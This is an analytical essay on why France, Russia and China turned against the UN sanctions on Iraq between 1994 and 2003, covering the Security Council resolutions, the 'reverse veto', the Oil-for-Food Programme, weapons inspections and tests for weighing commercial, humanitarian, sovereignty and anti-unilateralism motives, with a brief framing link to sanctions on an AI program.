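# Why France, Russia and China opposed the Iraq sanctions, and what their motives imply for sanctions against an AI program

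## The Iraq sanctions and the split in the Security Council, 1990–2003

From August 1990 to May 2003 the United Nations forbade nearly all trade and financial dealings with Iraq. The UN Security Council, whose decisions bind every member state, imposed these sanctions four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out, the Council kept the sanctions in place to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The Council's five permanent members, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China, can each veto its decisions. All five voted for the sanctions, but by 1994 France, Russia and China wanted to loosen them, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

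Accounts still disagree about why France, Russia and China turned against a policy they had approved. Some stress oil contracts and unpaid Iraqi debts. Others stress the suffering of Iraqi civilians, a dislike of open-ended interference in a state's affairs, or resistance to American military action without Council approval. The answer matters beyond Iraq because any sanctions that need the cooperation of rival powers could lose support in a similar way, including sanctions against an AI development program that breaks an international agreement. But the behavior of the Council's five permanent members is hard to understand without knowing the rules they were working under, some of which were odd.

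### Resolutions 661 and 687

On 6 August 1990 the UN Security Council adopted *Security Council resolution 661 (1990)*, which ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait and to keep money from reaching the Iraqi government. The resolution exempted medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, and Cuba and Yemen abstained. The Council also created a committee of all its members, which became known as the 661 Committee, to monitor the sanctions.

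The exemption for food and medicine helped Iraq less than it might seem. *Between Iraq and a hard place* (Herring, 2002), a critique of British policy, points out that Iraq imported most of both and, with its exports banned and its foreign assets frozen, could pay for them only from its cash reserves.

The purpose of all this was to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and by the end of February 1991 an army had done that. The sanctions might have ended there. Instead, on 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, laid down the terms of a cease-fire and tied the sanctions to them. Iraq had to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and of all missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. It had to hand over any material usable in a nuclear weapon and accept monitoring afterwards. It also had to respect the border with Kuwait,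 return looted property, pay compensation out of its oil revenue and honor its foreign debts. Twelve members voted for the resolution, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The country-by-country list in SIPRI's *UN Security Council voting record on Resolutions 661, 687, 1483, and 1546* (2016), compiled by a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, has France, Russia and China in favor both times. (Russia's vote was then the Soviet Union's.)

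Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, set a short timetable. Iraq had fifteen days to declare its weapons. UN officials had forty-five days to draw up a plan for inspection and destruction, and the work was to take another forty-five days once the Council approved the plan. On paper, at least, the members who voted for the resolution were not agreeing to the twelve more years of sanctions that followed.

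### Two ways out: paragraphs 21 and 22

Resolution 687 had separate exits for goods going into Iraq and goods coming out, and the conditions were different.

Paragraph 21 covered the ban on imports into Iraq. Every sixty days the Council would review the ban "in the light of the policies and practices of the Government of Iraq", including its record on all relevant Council resolutions, and decide whether to reduce or lift it. This was a test of general conduct with no defined point at which Iraq would pass, so a Council member could find Iraq had failed for almost any reason.

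Paragraph 22 covered Iraq's exports, which in practice meant oil. Once the Council had approved the compensation scheme and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps in paragraphs 8 to 13, the export ban would "have no further force or effect". Iraq did not have to end repression at home, account for missing Kuwaitis or return stolen property to meet this condition. A disarmed Iraq could therefore have sold oil freely while the Council still restricted its imports, though it would have owed a share of the revenue to the compensation fund. A separate ban on arms sales to Iraq would have stayed in force.

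By 1995 the permanent members disagreed about how to read these clauses, according to Sarah Graham-Brown, who wrote about the dispute that year for MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East. The United States and Britain opposed lifting the sanctions in stages. They wanted to keep them until Iraq had complied with every relevant resolution, and they counted Resolution 688, on Iraq's treatment of its own population, as one of these. France, Russia and China held that Iraq was coming close to meeting paragraph 22. France added that Iraq had to satisfy only the resolutions that the Council had adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, and that Resolution 688 was not one of them.

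The wording favored the three governments' side of this argument, because the export ban did have its own, narrower condition. The drafters had left the question of whether Iraq had met that condition to "Council agreement". American officials went well beyond the text. By 1997 they were publicly linking the end of sanctions to a change of regime in Baghdad, according to a 2000 article by the political scientist Marc Lynch, also for MERIP.

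### The reverse veto

A veto normally stops the Council from doing something. Under the UN Charter, a decision on any matter of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it. In the Iraq case the same rule kept something going. It worked like this:

1. The Council gave the trade bans no expiry date. They would run until it made a new decision.
2. That new decision could be a vote to ease the import ban under paragraph 21, or an agreement under paragraph 22 that Iraq had disarmed.
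3. Any permanent member could block either one.
4. If one did, the old decision stood and the sanctions continued.

Lifting the sanctions required the Council's agreement, so the United States could keep them in place without winning a vote, simply by withholding its consent. Even if the other fourteen members had all thought Iraq had disarmed, Iraq's oil would have stayed under embargo. If the Council had set a one-year limit in 1991, the United States and Britain would have needed a new resolution every year, and France, Russia or China could have ended the sanctions by vetoing the renewal.

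Graham-Brown called this power a reverse veto. She took her account from the scholar Ian Johnstone, who observed in 1994 that all five permanent members had to find the objectives met "as defined by each of them". The vague terms strengthened the power, because a permanent member could choose its own standard of compliance and hold the rest of the Council to it.

This meant that France, Russia and China could veto new measures against Iraq, abstain or complain, but could not repeal the old measures by voting. A government that wanted the sanctions gone had little to gain from forcing a vote it was sure to lose, so its voting record only partly reflects what it wanted.

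The reverse veto also did not ensure compliance with the sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a 2007 report for the US Congress, shows that Iraq kept selling oil to its neighbors in breach of the embargo, and that Council members, including the United States, knew of the sales and punished nobody. The United States even exempted Turkey and Jordan each year from the penalties that US law prescribed for such trade.

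### The Oil-for-Food Programme

Since the Council could not agree to lift the sanctions, it tried to soften them. In 1991 it offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil every six months to pay for food and medicine. Iraq refused, saying the offer was too small and infringed its sovereignty. Living conditions worsened sharply over the next four years. In April 1995 the Council tried again with Resolution 986, which set up the Oil-for-Food Programme and raised the figure to $2 billion. In May 1996 Iraq signed an agreement with the UN to carry it out. The Council described the programme as a "temporary measure" (UN Office of the Iraq Programme, *About the Programme*) and then renewed it in phases of roughly six months until 2003.

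Iraq's state oil company chose its buyers and negotiated each sale. A panel of UN oil experts reviewed the contract, and the 661 Committee approved the price. The buyer then paid into a UN account at the New York branch of a French bank, Banque Nationale de Paris, so that the money never passed through Baghdad. At first, 53 percent of the proceeds went to civilian goods for central and southern Iraq, 13 percent to the Kurdish north and 30 percent to victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Most of the rest paid for UN administration and weapons inspections. In December 2000 the Council cut the compensation share to 25 percent and raised the share for the center and south to 59 percent.

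Purchases followed a similar process. For each phase, the Iraqi government drew up a purchasing plan, which the UN Secretary-General approved. Iraq then chose its suppliers and signed contracts with them. (In the Kurdish north, UN agencies ran the program on Iraq's behalf.) The contracts went to the 661 Committee, and the supplier could ship if no member objected within two days for food and medicine, or seven days for most other goods. Inspection agents checked the goods at the border, and the supplier received payment from the UN account.

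Any member of the Committee could block a contract by placing a hold on it, because the Committee acted only by consensus of all fifteen members. It had adopted that rule for itself in August 1990, although the Security Council had no such rule, and the minutes do not make clear why (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005). Their report, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme*, came from an inquiry that the Secretary-General set up after allegations of corruption. The permanent members dominated the Committee in practice, although consensus formally gave Colombia or Finland the same power as the United States. One former chairman told the inquiry that his job was to bridge the gaps among the five. The United States often placed holds on dual-use goods, which are civilian items that could also serve a military purpose.

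The Council raised the ceiling on oil sales to about $5.26 billion per phase in February 1998 and abolished it in December 1999. In total, Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil to 248 companies under the Programme. The UN held the money, but Iraq decided which companies, and so which countries, got the business. Volcker and colleagues found that Iraq used this freedom to favor some countries and people over others. It also took illegal payments from buyers and suppliers.

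### The weapons inspectors

Sanctions relief under paragraph 22 depended on disarmament, so the people who measured it mattered a great deal. Under Resolution 687, a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear program. From April 1991 their inspectors checked Iraq's declarations, searched declared sites and others that UNSCOM chose, supervised the destruction of what they found, and set up long-term monitoring.

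The inspectors' reports seldom settled the argument over sanctions. From September 1994 UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, reported that the monitoring system was in place but that Iraq's account of its past programs was doubtful, and each camp quoted the half that supported its position. In the summer of 1995 a defector, Hussein Kamil, revealed that Iraq had been systematically deceiving the inspectors. In October 1998 UNSCOM judged the disarmament phase "possibly near its end" for missiles and chemical weapons, but it still had questions about biological weapons, the nerve agent VX, and weapons that Iraq had destroyed without witnesses. That December the IAEA reported that it had eliminated the nuclear program.

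Herring sees this as grudging compliance with most of the UN's demands, for which Iraq got nothing in return. That description is fair, but paragraph 22 required Iraq to complete all the disarmament steps, and the resolution offered nothing for completing only some of them.

Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM in August 1998. UNSCOM pulled out in November and returned when Iraq backed down. The inspectors left again on 15 December, and the next day the United States and Britain began air strikes without Council authorization. Apart from IAEA visits under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq knew of in advance, inspections stopped for almost four years. During that time nobody could certify that Iraq had disarmed, so the Council could not have applied paragraph 22 even if it had been willing to. With the inspectors gone, UN relief staff with no training in weapons inspection took over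 checking how Iraq used dual-use imports under the Programme. The United States and Britain considered these checks inadequate and placed many holds.

In December 1999 the Council tried to restart inspections with Resolution 1284, on which France, Russia and China abstained. The resolution created a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, and offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated. Each suspension would last 120 days. Sanctions would then return unless the Council renewed the suspension, so any permanent member could have restored them by vetoing the renewal. UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002 and withdrew just before the war began in March 2003.

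### Timeline

- **August 1990 to April 1991.** All five permanent members vote for Resolutions 661 and 687.
- **Early 1994.** France, Russia and China begin to dissent openly. In March the Council fails for the first time to agree on a statement after a sanctions review, as Lynch records.
- **December 1996.** Iraq makes its first oil sales under the Programme.
- **December 1998.** The inspectors leave, and the United States and Britain bomb Iraq.
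- **2001 to 2002.** The Council debates the reform known as smart sanctions and adopts it in May 2002 as Resolution 1409. From then on the 661 Committee reviews only contracts containing items from a list of dual-use goods.
- **March to May 2003.** A US-led force invades Iraq and overthrows Saddam Hussein. On 22 May the Council ends most of the sanctions with Resolution 1483, by fourteen votes to none. All five permanent members vote in favor, and Syria does not vote.

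## The rival explanations and what would tell them apart

In the summer of 2001 Russia blocked a British plan for an early form of smart sanctions, which would have let most civilian goods into Iraq without review by the 661 Committee. Two British officials who had followed the negotiations closely later explained the refusal differently to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation into the 2003 war. Sir John Sawers, who had advised the prime minister on foreign affairs, said senior Russians had told Britain that they were worried about their commercial position in Iraq. Sir Jeremy Greenstock, then ambassador to the UN, said Russia wanted to end the sanctions altogether because it thought they were no longer justified.

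Both explanations fit the refusal, so we can't use it to choose between them. We need to know what each implies about other occasions, which requires stating them more precisely than their proponents usually do.

### The commercial explanation

1. Companies, officials or the treasury in a country stood to gain from Iraqi oil, from sales to Iraq or from the repayment of Iraqi debt.
2. Opposing the sanctions made those gains bigger or more likely.
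3. The government opposed the sanctions for this reason. With nothing to gain, it would have gone on supporting them or objected far less.

This account comes mostly from American and British officials and commentators. An early version came from Stephen Grummon, a scholar on leave from the US State Department, who argued in the Washington Institute's *Russian and French Policy Toward Iraq* (1994) that Iraq was the last big Gulf market open to France and Russia, because American firms dominated the Arabian peninsula and German firms were taking over in Iran. Both also wanted Iraq to pay its debts. In June 2001 a State Department spokesman questioned the motives of Council members "with extensive commercial relationships with Iraq", as Wagner reported in *UN Security Council Not Likely To Agree on Iraqi Sanctions* (2001). *The 'Big Debate'*, an April 2003 editorial in the Christian Science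 Monitor, accused France and Russia of holding up Iraqi oil exports to protect their oil interests.

Step 2 is complicated because these countries may also have had commercial reasons to keep the sanctions. Debts and new oil fields would bring in money only once the sanctions ended, but Oil-for-Food contracts, which Iraq could steer to its friends, were profitable while the sanctions lasted. Global Policy Forum's *Iraq Sanctions* (2002), a report by a group of church, aid and policy organizations that wanted the sanctions lifted, pointed out that some countries might do better out of these political contracts than in an open market. The Russia scholar Michael McFaul told Salon (2002) that Moscow, an oil exporter, feared a smooth American overthrow of Saddam Hussein because it might lower oil prices over the long term. A full return of Iraqi oil to the market by any other route could also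 have lowered prices.

A government that cared only about money might have wanted the sanctions gone, wanted to be seen complaining about them, or privately preferred to keep them. If the commercial explanation covers all three, it can never be proved wrong. The version worth testing is that a government's position followed the most valuable deals it could realistically get at the time.

A second reason for care is that the same argument can be made about the United States and Britain, as Global Policy Forum did. Four of the world's five largest oil companies were American or British, and the sanctions kept their French, Russian and Chinese rivals out of Iraq. Anyone who treats French and Russian contracts as proof of motive has to explain why these American and British commercial interests aren't also proof.

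### The humanitarian explanation

1. The government believed that the sanctions were doing grave harm to Iraqi civilians.
2. It judged the harm too great for whatever the sanctions achieved, and expected looser sanctions to reduce it.
3. It opposed the sanctions for this reason, and would have done so with nothing to sell.

French and Chinese officials said such things in public. In 2000 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, called the sanctions "cruel, ineffective and dangerous". In a Council debate in December 1999, the Chinese ambassador, Qin Huasun, spoke of an urgent need to relieve "tremendous, inhumane suffering".

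Global Policy Forum, one of the critics that documented the suffering, argued that the harm to civilians was reason enough to lift the sanctions. It did not argue that this harm motivated France, Russia and China, and it wrote that commercial interests inclined them to leniency. One can therefore accept everything the critics said about hunger and disease and still reject the humanitarian explanation.

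### The sovereignty explanation

1. The government held that outsiders may coerce a state only for a limited purpose that they state in advance.
2. It thought the Iraq sanctions had outrun their purpose or had no clear end.
3. It opposed them for this reason, even though the Council had approved them.

Qin complained in the same debate that Resolution 1284 gave Iraq no "light at the end of the tunnel". The French ambassador, Alain Dejammet, said it was unclear how the Council would ever decide to suspend the sanctions. Greenstock's reading of Russian policy in 2001 partly fits this explanation, since he told the Iraq Inquiry that Russia would not extend the sanctions without clear steps Iraq could take to get out of them.

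Objections to the sanctions began before the open split of 1994. Samuel Helfont, a historian who has worked in the archives of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, writes in *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) that by the summer of 1991 China, India, Yemen and Cuba were leading a Security Council majority that wanted to ease the sanctions out of concern for civilians and Iraqi sovereignty.

### The unilateral-force explanation

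1. The government could not match American power, but it did have a veto, so its influence depended on keeping decisions inside the Council.
2. The United States was using Iraq's breaches of Council resolutions as grounds for air strikes, and was seeking a change of regime that the Council had never approved.
3. The government opposed the sanctions to take away those grounds and bring decisions back to the Council.

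The Russian ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, came close to saying this in December 1999. He objected to language requiring Iraq's "full co-operation" because the United States and Britain had used the lack of it as a pretext for their strikes a year earlier. In the autumn of 2002 the French prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, urged Washington to stay with a "vision of collective security that rests on the law", Fox News reported. Paul Saunders, a Russia analyst in Washington, said in an article archived by Global Policy Forum that the UN was the only place where Russia and China had any leverage over American decisions.

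An academic version of this argument concerns the debate before the 2003 war. Paul, in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), treats resistance to that war as attempted "soft balancing", in which weaker states check a stronger one through institutions and informal cooperation rather than arms and alliances. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005), disagree. They find that France mostly objected to this particular policy and wanted to keep its bargaining power in the Council, and that Russia refused to give up much to constrain the United States. This counts against the idea that France and Russia feared American power as such. It is consistent with the more modest claim in the three steps above, that they wanted a say in how the United States used its power.

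The sovereignty and unilateral-force explanations are easy to confuse because both involve complaints about Washington, but they predict different reactions to a harsh, open-ended measure that the whole Council controls. A government that cares about sovereignty should dislike such a measure, while one that cares mainly about unilateral force can accept it.

None of the four explanations covers the possibility that a government simply thought the sanctions were a bad way to deal with Saddam Hussein. Védrine expressed this view in two of his three adjectives, "ineffective" and "dangerous". Brooks and Wohlforth treat honest disagreement over policy as a separate explanation, and it should remain under consideration. We would expect a government that held this view to have been keen on other ways of disarming Iraq, such as inspections.

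### Motives, justifications and what a government could afford

A motive here is a consideration without which the government would have acted differently. A justification is the reason a government gives to others. Other conditions make a policy easier to pursue at home or abroad, whatever the motive behind it. People arguing about Iraq often confuse these three, especially when they discuss civilian suffering, which could have been all of them.

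Helfont describes French President Jacques Chirac as a Gaullist who resisted American dominance almost by instinct, and adds that Iraqi inducements to French officials may have affected policy. In his account, the humanitarian crisis gave Chirac "political options he otherwise would have lacked". French voters sympathized with Iraqis, so breaking with Washington carried little political risk at home. Suffering in Iraq could therefore have been essential to French policy even if it had moved nobody in the French government, although Helfont also thinks that government was more sympathetic than the American one.

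Public anger had a stronger effect in Russia. Nationalists and communists used the crisis against President Boris Yeltsin, and Helfont argues that their pressure forced the government to change course. If he is right, public anger did more than make the policy politically easier. But Yeltsin would then have acted to protect himself from his opponents rather than for humanitarian reasons.

Diplomatic risks also matter. Brooks and Wohlforth note that when President Vladimir Putin came out against the invasion in early 2003, France and Germany had already agreed to lead the opposition, so he could expect Washington to blame them more than him. This helps explain his timing but explains little about his motives.

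Justifications are weak evidence of motive because a government can choose whichever one suits its audience. Brooks and Wohlforth observe that leaders seeking economic gain may find it convenient to justify it in high-minded terms, and that leaders with domestic reasons for a policy are unlikely to admit them. An embarrassing justification should therefore count for more than a flattering one. Wagner reported that in June 2001 Lavrov told the Council the British plan would damage the legitimate economic interests of many countries, including Russia. He had less to gain at the UN from saying that than from talking about hungry children. But admitting an interest does not show that it was decisive, and he may also have been speaking to Iraq, which was awarding the contracts.

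### Why opposition alone proves little

All four explanations were meant to account for French, Russian and Chinese opposition to the sanctions, so that opposition can't be used to choose among them. The reverse veto makes the choice harder, because the three governments could call for an end to the sanctions without having to live with the result. They could have had almost any motive for taking a position that had so few consequences for them.

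A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little we learn from such behavior. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a government's main motive was commercial, and a 20 percent chance for each of the other three explanations. The government then abstains on a resolution. The updated probability of each explanation is its starting probability times the chance of an abstention if that explanation were true, divided by the sum of the four products. For the humanitarian explanation, this is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, divided by 0.80, or about 19 percent, down from 20 percent.

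| Explanation (all figures invented) | Starting belief | Chance it would abstain | Belief after abstention | Chance it would reject relief that costs it trade | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 61% |
| Humanitarian | 20% | 75% | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| Sovereignty | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Unilateral-force | 20% | 85% | 21% | 40% | 16% |

The abstention barely changes the probabilities of the explanations, because all of them made it about equally likely. In the last two columns, the same government rejects a plan that would bring civilians more goods but take business from its own companies. The invented chances of that rejection range from 10 to 80 percent across the explanations, so this one event nearly eliminates the humanitarian explanation.

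Looking at more abstentions would not help much in telling the explanations apart. The chance of an abstention differs between them by too little for anyone to estimate, and a government that has abstained once for some reason will probably do so again for the same reason.

### Five discriminating tests

The useful events are ones where a government could not have everything it might have wanted. Brooks and Wohlforth put the question as how much leaders "are willing to give up" for a goal they profess, and the same question works for all four explanations. These are the predictions:

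| Test | Commercial | Humanitarian | Sovereignty | Unilateral-force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opposition grows as deals come within reach | It grows as conditions worsen and eases as relief arrives | It grows as the original purpose is met or the demands expand | It jumps after force, or threats of force, without Council approval |
| Differences between the three governments | The one with most money at stake in Iraq objects most | Objections follow each government's view of the harm, whatever its trade | China, the firmest advocate of non-intervention, objects at least as much as the others | Russia and China, with least influence in Washington outside the UN, object most |
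| Offers of trade | The government moves toward the better offer | It does not move | It does not move | It moves only for a say over the use of force |
| Relief that threatens its trade | It refuses or delays | It accepts | It accepts if the plan includes a way out of sanctions | It accepts if the wording gives no excuse for force |
| Sanctions where it has little money at stake | It goes along | It objects where civilians suffer comparable harm | It objects to any open-ended sanctions | It objects where the United States may act alone |

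The timing of the split's start doesn't help tell the explanations apart, because each fits the same dates. Graham-Brown, writing for MERIP, noted that Iraq decided in late 1993 to press for a full end to sanctions, and that by early 1995 France and Russia were discussing terms for new oil fields. In the same years, Iraqi living standards were falling and disarmament was making progress. The start of the Oil-for-Food Programme is a more useful test. Once supplies began to arrive in the spring of 1997, there was more business to win and somewhat less hunger. The commercial explanation predicts louder opposition after that and the humanitarian explanation predicts quieter opposition, though a sincere critic could reply that the relief was far too small. The air strikes of December 1998 offer a similar test of the unilateral-force explanation.

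Comparing the three governments requires knowing what each had at stake, but sources disagree about China's commercial interests in Iraq. *Driving forces in war-wary nations* (Christian Science Monitor, 2003) cites experts who thought China had only one small oil contract there, while Global Policy Forum listed China beside France and Russia as having very substantial commercial interests. The experts in the newspaper also said that China needed American help to join the world economy fully. A mild Chinese position could therefore reflect either a small stake in Iraq or a large stake in trade with America that outweighed China's dislike of intervention. Counting whichever trade fits China's position would bias the test, so the commercial explanation here covers only money in Iraq, and dependence on the United States is a separate reason for restraint.

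Before the war, both Iraq and the United States made Russia economic offers, and whether Russia could believe them matters as much as their size. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, Iraq offered deals that were worth something only if Saddam Hussein survived, while American officials promised to honor Russian oil contracts if he fell. McFaul thought that the Bush administration would never honor the contracts and that Russia should concentrate on recovering its debt. A government that rejects an offer it does not believe may still care about money. Putin once joked to the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that he was "all in favour" of sanctions if someone compensated Russia for the $8 billion that Iraq owed it. Nobody took him up on it, so we don't know whether compensation would have won Russia's support.

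The fourth test, whether a government accepts relief that threatens its trade, is probably the best of the five, since the commercial and humanitarian explanations predict opposite actions. It is weaker at separating the commercial explanation from the sovereignty one. A government may reject a relief plan because its firms would lose business, or because the plan would make the sanctions easier to keep forever. Sawers and Greenstock differed about Russia in roughly this way. If the government drops its objections once the plan includes an end date, that supports the sovereignty explanation, whereas dropping them once its own contracts are safe, with the plan otherwise unchanged, supports the commercial one.

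We can test these explanations by looking at how the three governments treated sanctions on other countries, where Iraqi money was not at stake but their principles should still apply. It is hard to find cases that are otherwise similar. Global Policy Forum noted in 2002 that the Security Council had not imposed comprehensive economic sanctions on anyone since 1994. A government that opposed the Iraq sanctions for humanitarian reasons could consistently support an arms embargo or a travel ban elsewhere, because those harm civilians much less.

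### Mixed motives

Many writers on the three governments think they had several motives. Grummon cited markets and debt as well as a search for political position in the Gulf. Graham-Brown cited both Russia's commercial interests and its wish to reassert itself as a world power. The Christian Science Monitor wrote of a "mix of higher ideals and lower desires". Joel Wuthnow's *Chinese Diplomacy and the UN Security Council Beyond the Veto* presents China as torn between protecting its stakes in several "rogue regimes" and its other aims.

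Each government very likely had more than one reason for opposing the sanctions, but that claim is of little use by itself, because nothing a government did could contradict it. A mixed-motive explanation becomes testable if it means that at least two reasons each mattered enough to the same government that removing either one would have noticeably weakened its opposition.

If this version is right, the government would give up a limited amount of trade for the sake of relief or a clear end to the sanctions. It would still object to comparable sanctions where it had no money at stake, but less strongly than it did over Iraq.

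An explanation that combines commercial, humanitarian and legal motives would be wrong about a government that always put the same motive first, whatever the cost to the others. Suppose a government rejected every relief plan that threatened its contracts, accepted every plan that protected them, and supported equally harsh sanctions on countries where it had no business. Commercial interest would then be enough to explain its behavior, because its humanitarian and legal arguments would have made no visible difference. If it instead objected just as strongly to sanctions where it had nothing to sell, and gave up profitable contracts to get relief to civilians, the explanation would not need the commercial motive.

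Motives are harder to tell apart when a government had two and each was strong enough by itself to make it oppose the sanctions. Removing one would not have ended the opposition, so compromises over Iraq would not reveal that both were sufficient. Checking this requires a case where one motive is present without the other. If the government does not oppose sanctions there, the motive that is present was not enough by itself.

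Finally, the three governments could appear to have mixed motives as a group even if each had only one. Russia might have acted for money, China for sovereignty and France to keep a say over the American use of force. The tests therefore have to be applied to each government separately.

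## Votes, speeches and draft resolutions

Between 1991 and 2000, France, Russia and China never voted against a Security Council resolution on Iraq. They usually voted in favor and sometimes abstained, and France once refused to take part in a vote. The votes alone do little to show which explanation of their motives is right. But the members bargained over the wording before each vote and gave their reasons in public, and the changes a government asked for are often better evidence of its motives than its vote.

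France and Russia had dissented in other ways first. Marc Lynch, in his article for MERIP, records that the French defense minister publicly rejected the American case for military action in October 1994, and that both governments denounced American strikes on southern Iraq in September 1996. As late as June 1997 the whole Council could still agree to condemn Iraq. These were the main votes after that:

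| Resolution | What the Council did | For–against–abstaining | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1134, October 1997 | Threatened a travel ban on officials who obstructed inspectors | 10–0–5 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| 1137, November 1997 | Imposed the travel ban | 15–0–0 | For | For | For |
| 1154, March 1998 | Warned Iraq of "severest consequences" | 15–0–0 | For | For | For |
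| 1205, November 1998 | Condemned Iraq for ending cooperation | 15–0–0 | For | For | For |
| 1280, 3 December 1999 | Extended the Oil-for-Food Programme by one week | 11–0–3 | Did not vote | Abstained | Abstained |
| 1284, 17 December 1999 | Created new inspectors and offered to suspend sanctions | 11–0–4 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

### A travel ban, 1997

In October 1997 UNSCOM's new head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still blocking some inspections. Nine Council members drafted Resolution 1134, which would bar the officials responsible from traveling abroad if Iraq blocked inspections again in the next six months, and would postpone the regular reviews of the sanctions until April. According to the transcript of the debate, the UN Security Council's *3826th Meeting* (1997), France, Russia, China, Egypt and Kenya abstained.

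Sergey Lavrov, the Russian ambassador, said it made no sense to list people to punish before deciding whether to punish anyone. He also complained that the text left out the IAEA's favorable report on the nuclear program. Liu Jieyi of China asked for respect for Iraq's sovereignty and said China was "never in favour of imposing sanctions against any State indiscriminately". Alain Dejammet of France thought some paragraphs might give the false impression that new sanctions had already begun. Bill Richardson, the American ambassador, rejected the argument that Iraq had blocked only six inspections out of 670, saying that by that logic a man who walked into a bank 670 times and robbed it six times would be substantially law-abiding.

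Humanitarian concern does little to explain the abstentions. A travel ban on officials would not have worsened civilian hunger, and none of the three speakers complained about the postponed reviews, which were at least a formal route to relief. The ban would not have reduced anyone's trade either, although a government hoping for contracts might have abstained as a favor to Baghdad. Legal and sovereignty objections fit the Russian and Chinese speeches better. The French objection was so slight that it is hard to believe it was the whole reason. But Kenya, which had no oil company competing for Iraqi fields, also abstained over the balance and tone of the text.

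Six days after the vote, Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave. In November the Council imposed the travel ban, and this time all three governments voted for it. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes Lavrov saying the Council had "no other way out than to adopt concrete measures". He added that nobody could use the resolution to justify force.

### The December 1998 strikes

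The same worry about force dominated the next negotiation. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reached an agreement with Iraq on access for inspectors, and Britain and Japan proposed a resolution warning Iraq not to break it. In a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, the Costa Rican ambassador attributed the delay in agreeing on a text to "a problem of automaticity". Opponents feared that the wording would let the United States attack without returning to the Council. The members passed Resolution 1154 unanimously. The United States then claimed that it needed no further authorization, and Lynch reports that every other member except Britain disagreed.

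On 31 October 1998 Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM. According to Lynch, this bewildered French and Russian officials because the Council had been moving toward their position. Five days later France and Russia voted with the rest of the Council for Resolution 1205, which called Iraq's decision a "flagrant violation" of the cease-fire terms and did not mention force.

The United States and Britain began bombing on 16 December, while the Council was meeting privately to discuss a new report from Butler. In the public meeting that night, the UN Security Council's *3955th Meeting* (1998), British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock argued that Resolution 1205 had "implicitly revived" the Council's authorization of the 1991 war. France, Russia and China had voted for that resolution six weeks earlier. From then on, they had reason to fear that any vote to condemn Iraq might later serve as permission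 to bomb it.

France's reaction that night was much milder than Russia's or China's. Lavrov called the strikes a gross violation of the UN Charter and said that no state could "assume the functions of a world policeman". The Chinese ambassador, Qin Huasun, condemned them and said China was "deeply shocked". Both demanded an immediate halt. Dejammet read out a communiqué in which France "deplores the chain of events" and regretted the human consequences, but also regretted Iraq's failure to cooperate fully. France did not call the strikes illegal or ask for them to stop.

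Lavrov (1998), in *Letter dated 17 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, circulated a statement by President Boris Yeltsin that repeated the legal charge and spoke of "indignation". Russia also recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London for consultations, a conspicuous protest but an easy one to reverse. More consequentially, the lower house of the Russian parliament put off ratifying START II, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States. But Yeltsin wanted that treaty, so the delay is better evidence of his opponents' views than of his own.

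Russia and China objected most strongly to the strikes, as the unilateral-force explanation predicted. The commercial explanation fits less well. China condemned the bombing far more harshly than France did, even though Iraqi oil mattered much more to French companies than to Chinese ones, at least on the lower estimates of China's stake.

### The no-fly zones and Washington's stated aim

France took longer to break with the use of force. The United States, Britain and France began patrolling northern Iraq in 1991 to protect the Kurds and southern Iraq in 1992 to protect the Shia, and barred Iraqi aircraft from both areas. The Council never authorized these no-fly zones. In January 1993 French aircraft joined American and British ones in bombing targets in the south.

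In September 1996, after American strikes on Iraq, France refused to patrol a northward extension of the southern no-fly zone. At the end of that year it withdrew from the northern patrols, saying the operation no longer had a humanitarian component. It stopped flying in the south after the strikes of December 1998.

Two of these three steps came just after the United States had used force without Council approval. Leaving the patrols was more than a verbal protest, because France gave up some influence over them. But leaving also saved money, kept French pilots out of danger and pleased the Iraqi government, with which French oil companies were negotiating. The 1993 raid shows that France did not always object to bombing Iraq without a new resolution. Its objection grew as American policy moved away from French policy.

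The American desire to remove Saddam Hussein was part of that divergence, but it dated from at least May 1991, when President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam held power. The three governments tolerated this position for nearly three years. It became more important as disarmament advanced and Iraq approached the point where paragraph 22 might apply. In October 1998 President Bill Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support efforts to remove the Iraqi regime.

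After the vote on Resolution 1284 in December 1999, the American diplomat Peter Burleigh said that the United States considered Iraqi compliance "highly unlikely as long as Saddam Hussein remains in power" (UN Security Council, *4084th Meeting*, 1999). If Iraq did comply, he said, the Council "can decide whether" to suspend sanctions. Listeners could conclude that the United States might still use its reverse veto to keep sanctions in place even after Iraq disarmed.

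Lynch thinks statements of this kind took American policy beyond what the Council had agreed, and that France, Russia and China increasingly felt the Council was hostage to particular American interests. This supports the sovereignty and unilateral-force explanations but doesn't rule out the commercial one, because a government whose companies had deals with Saddam also had a reason to want him to stay in power.

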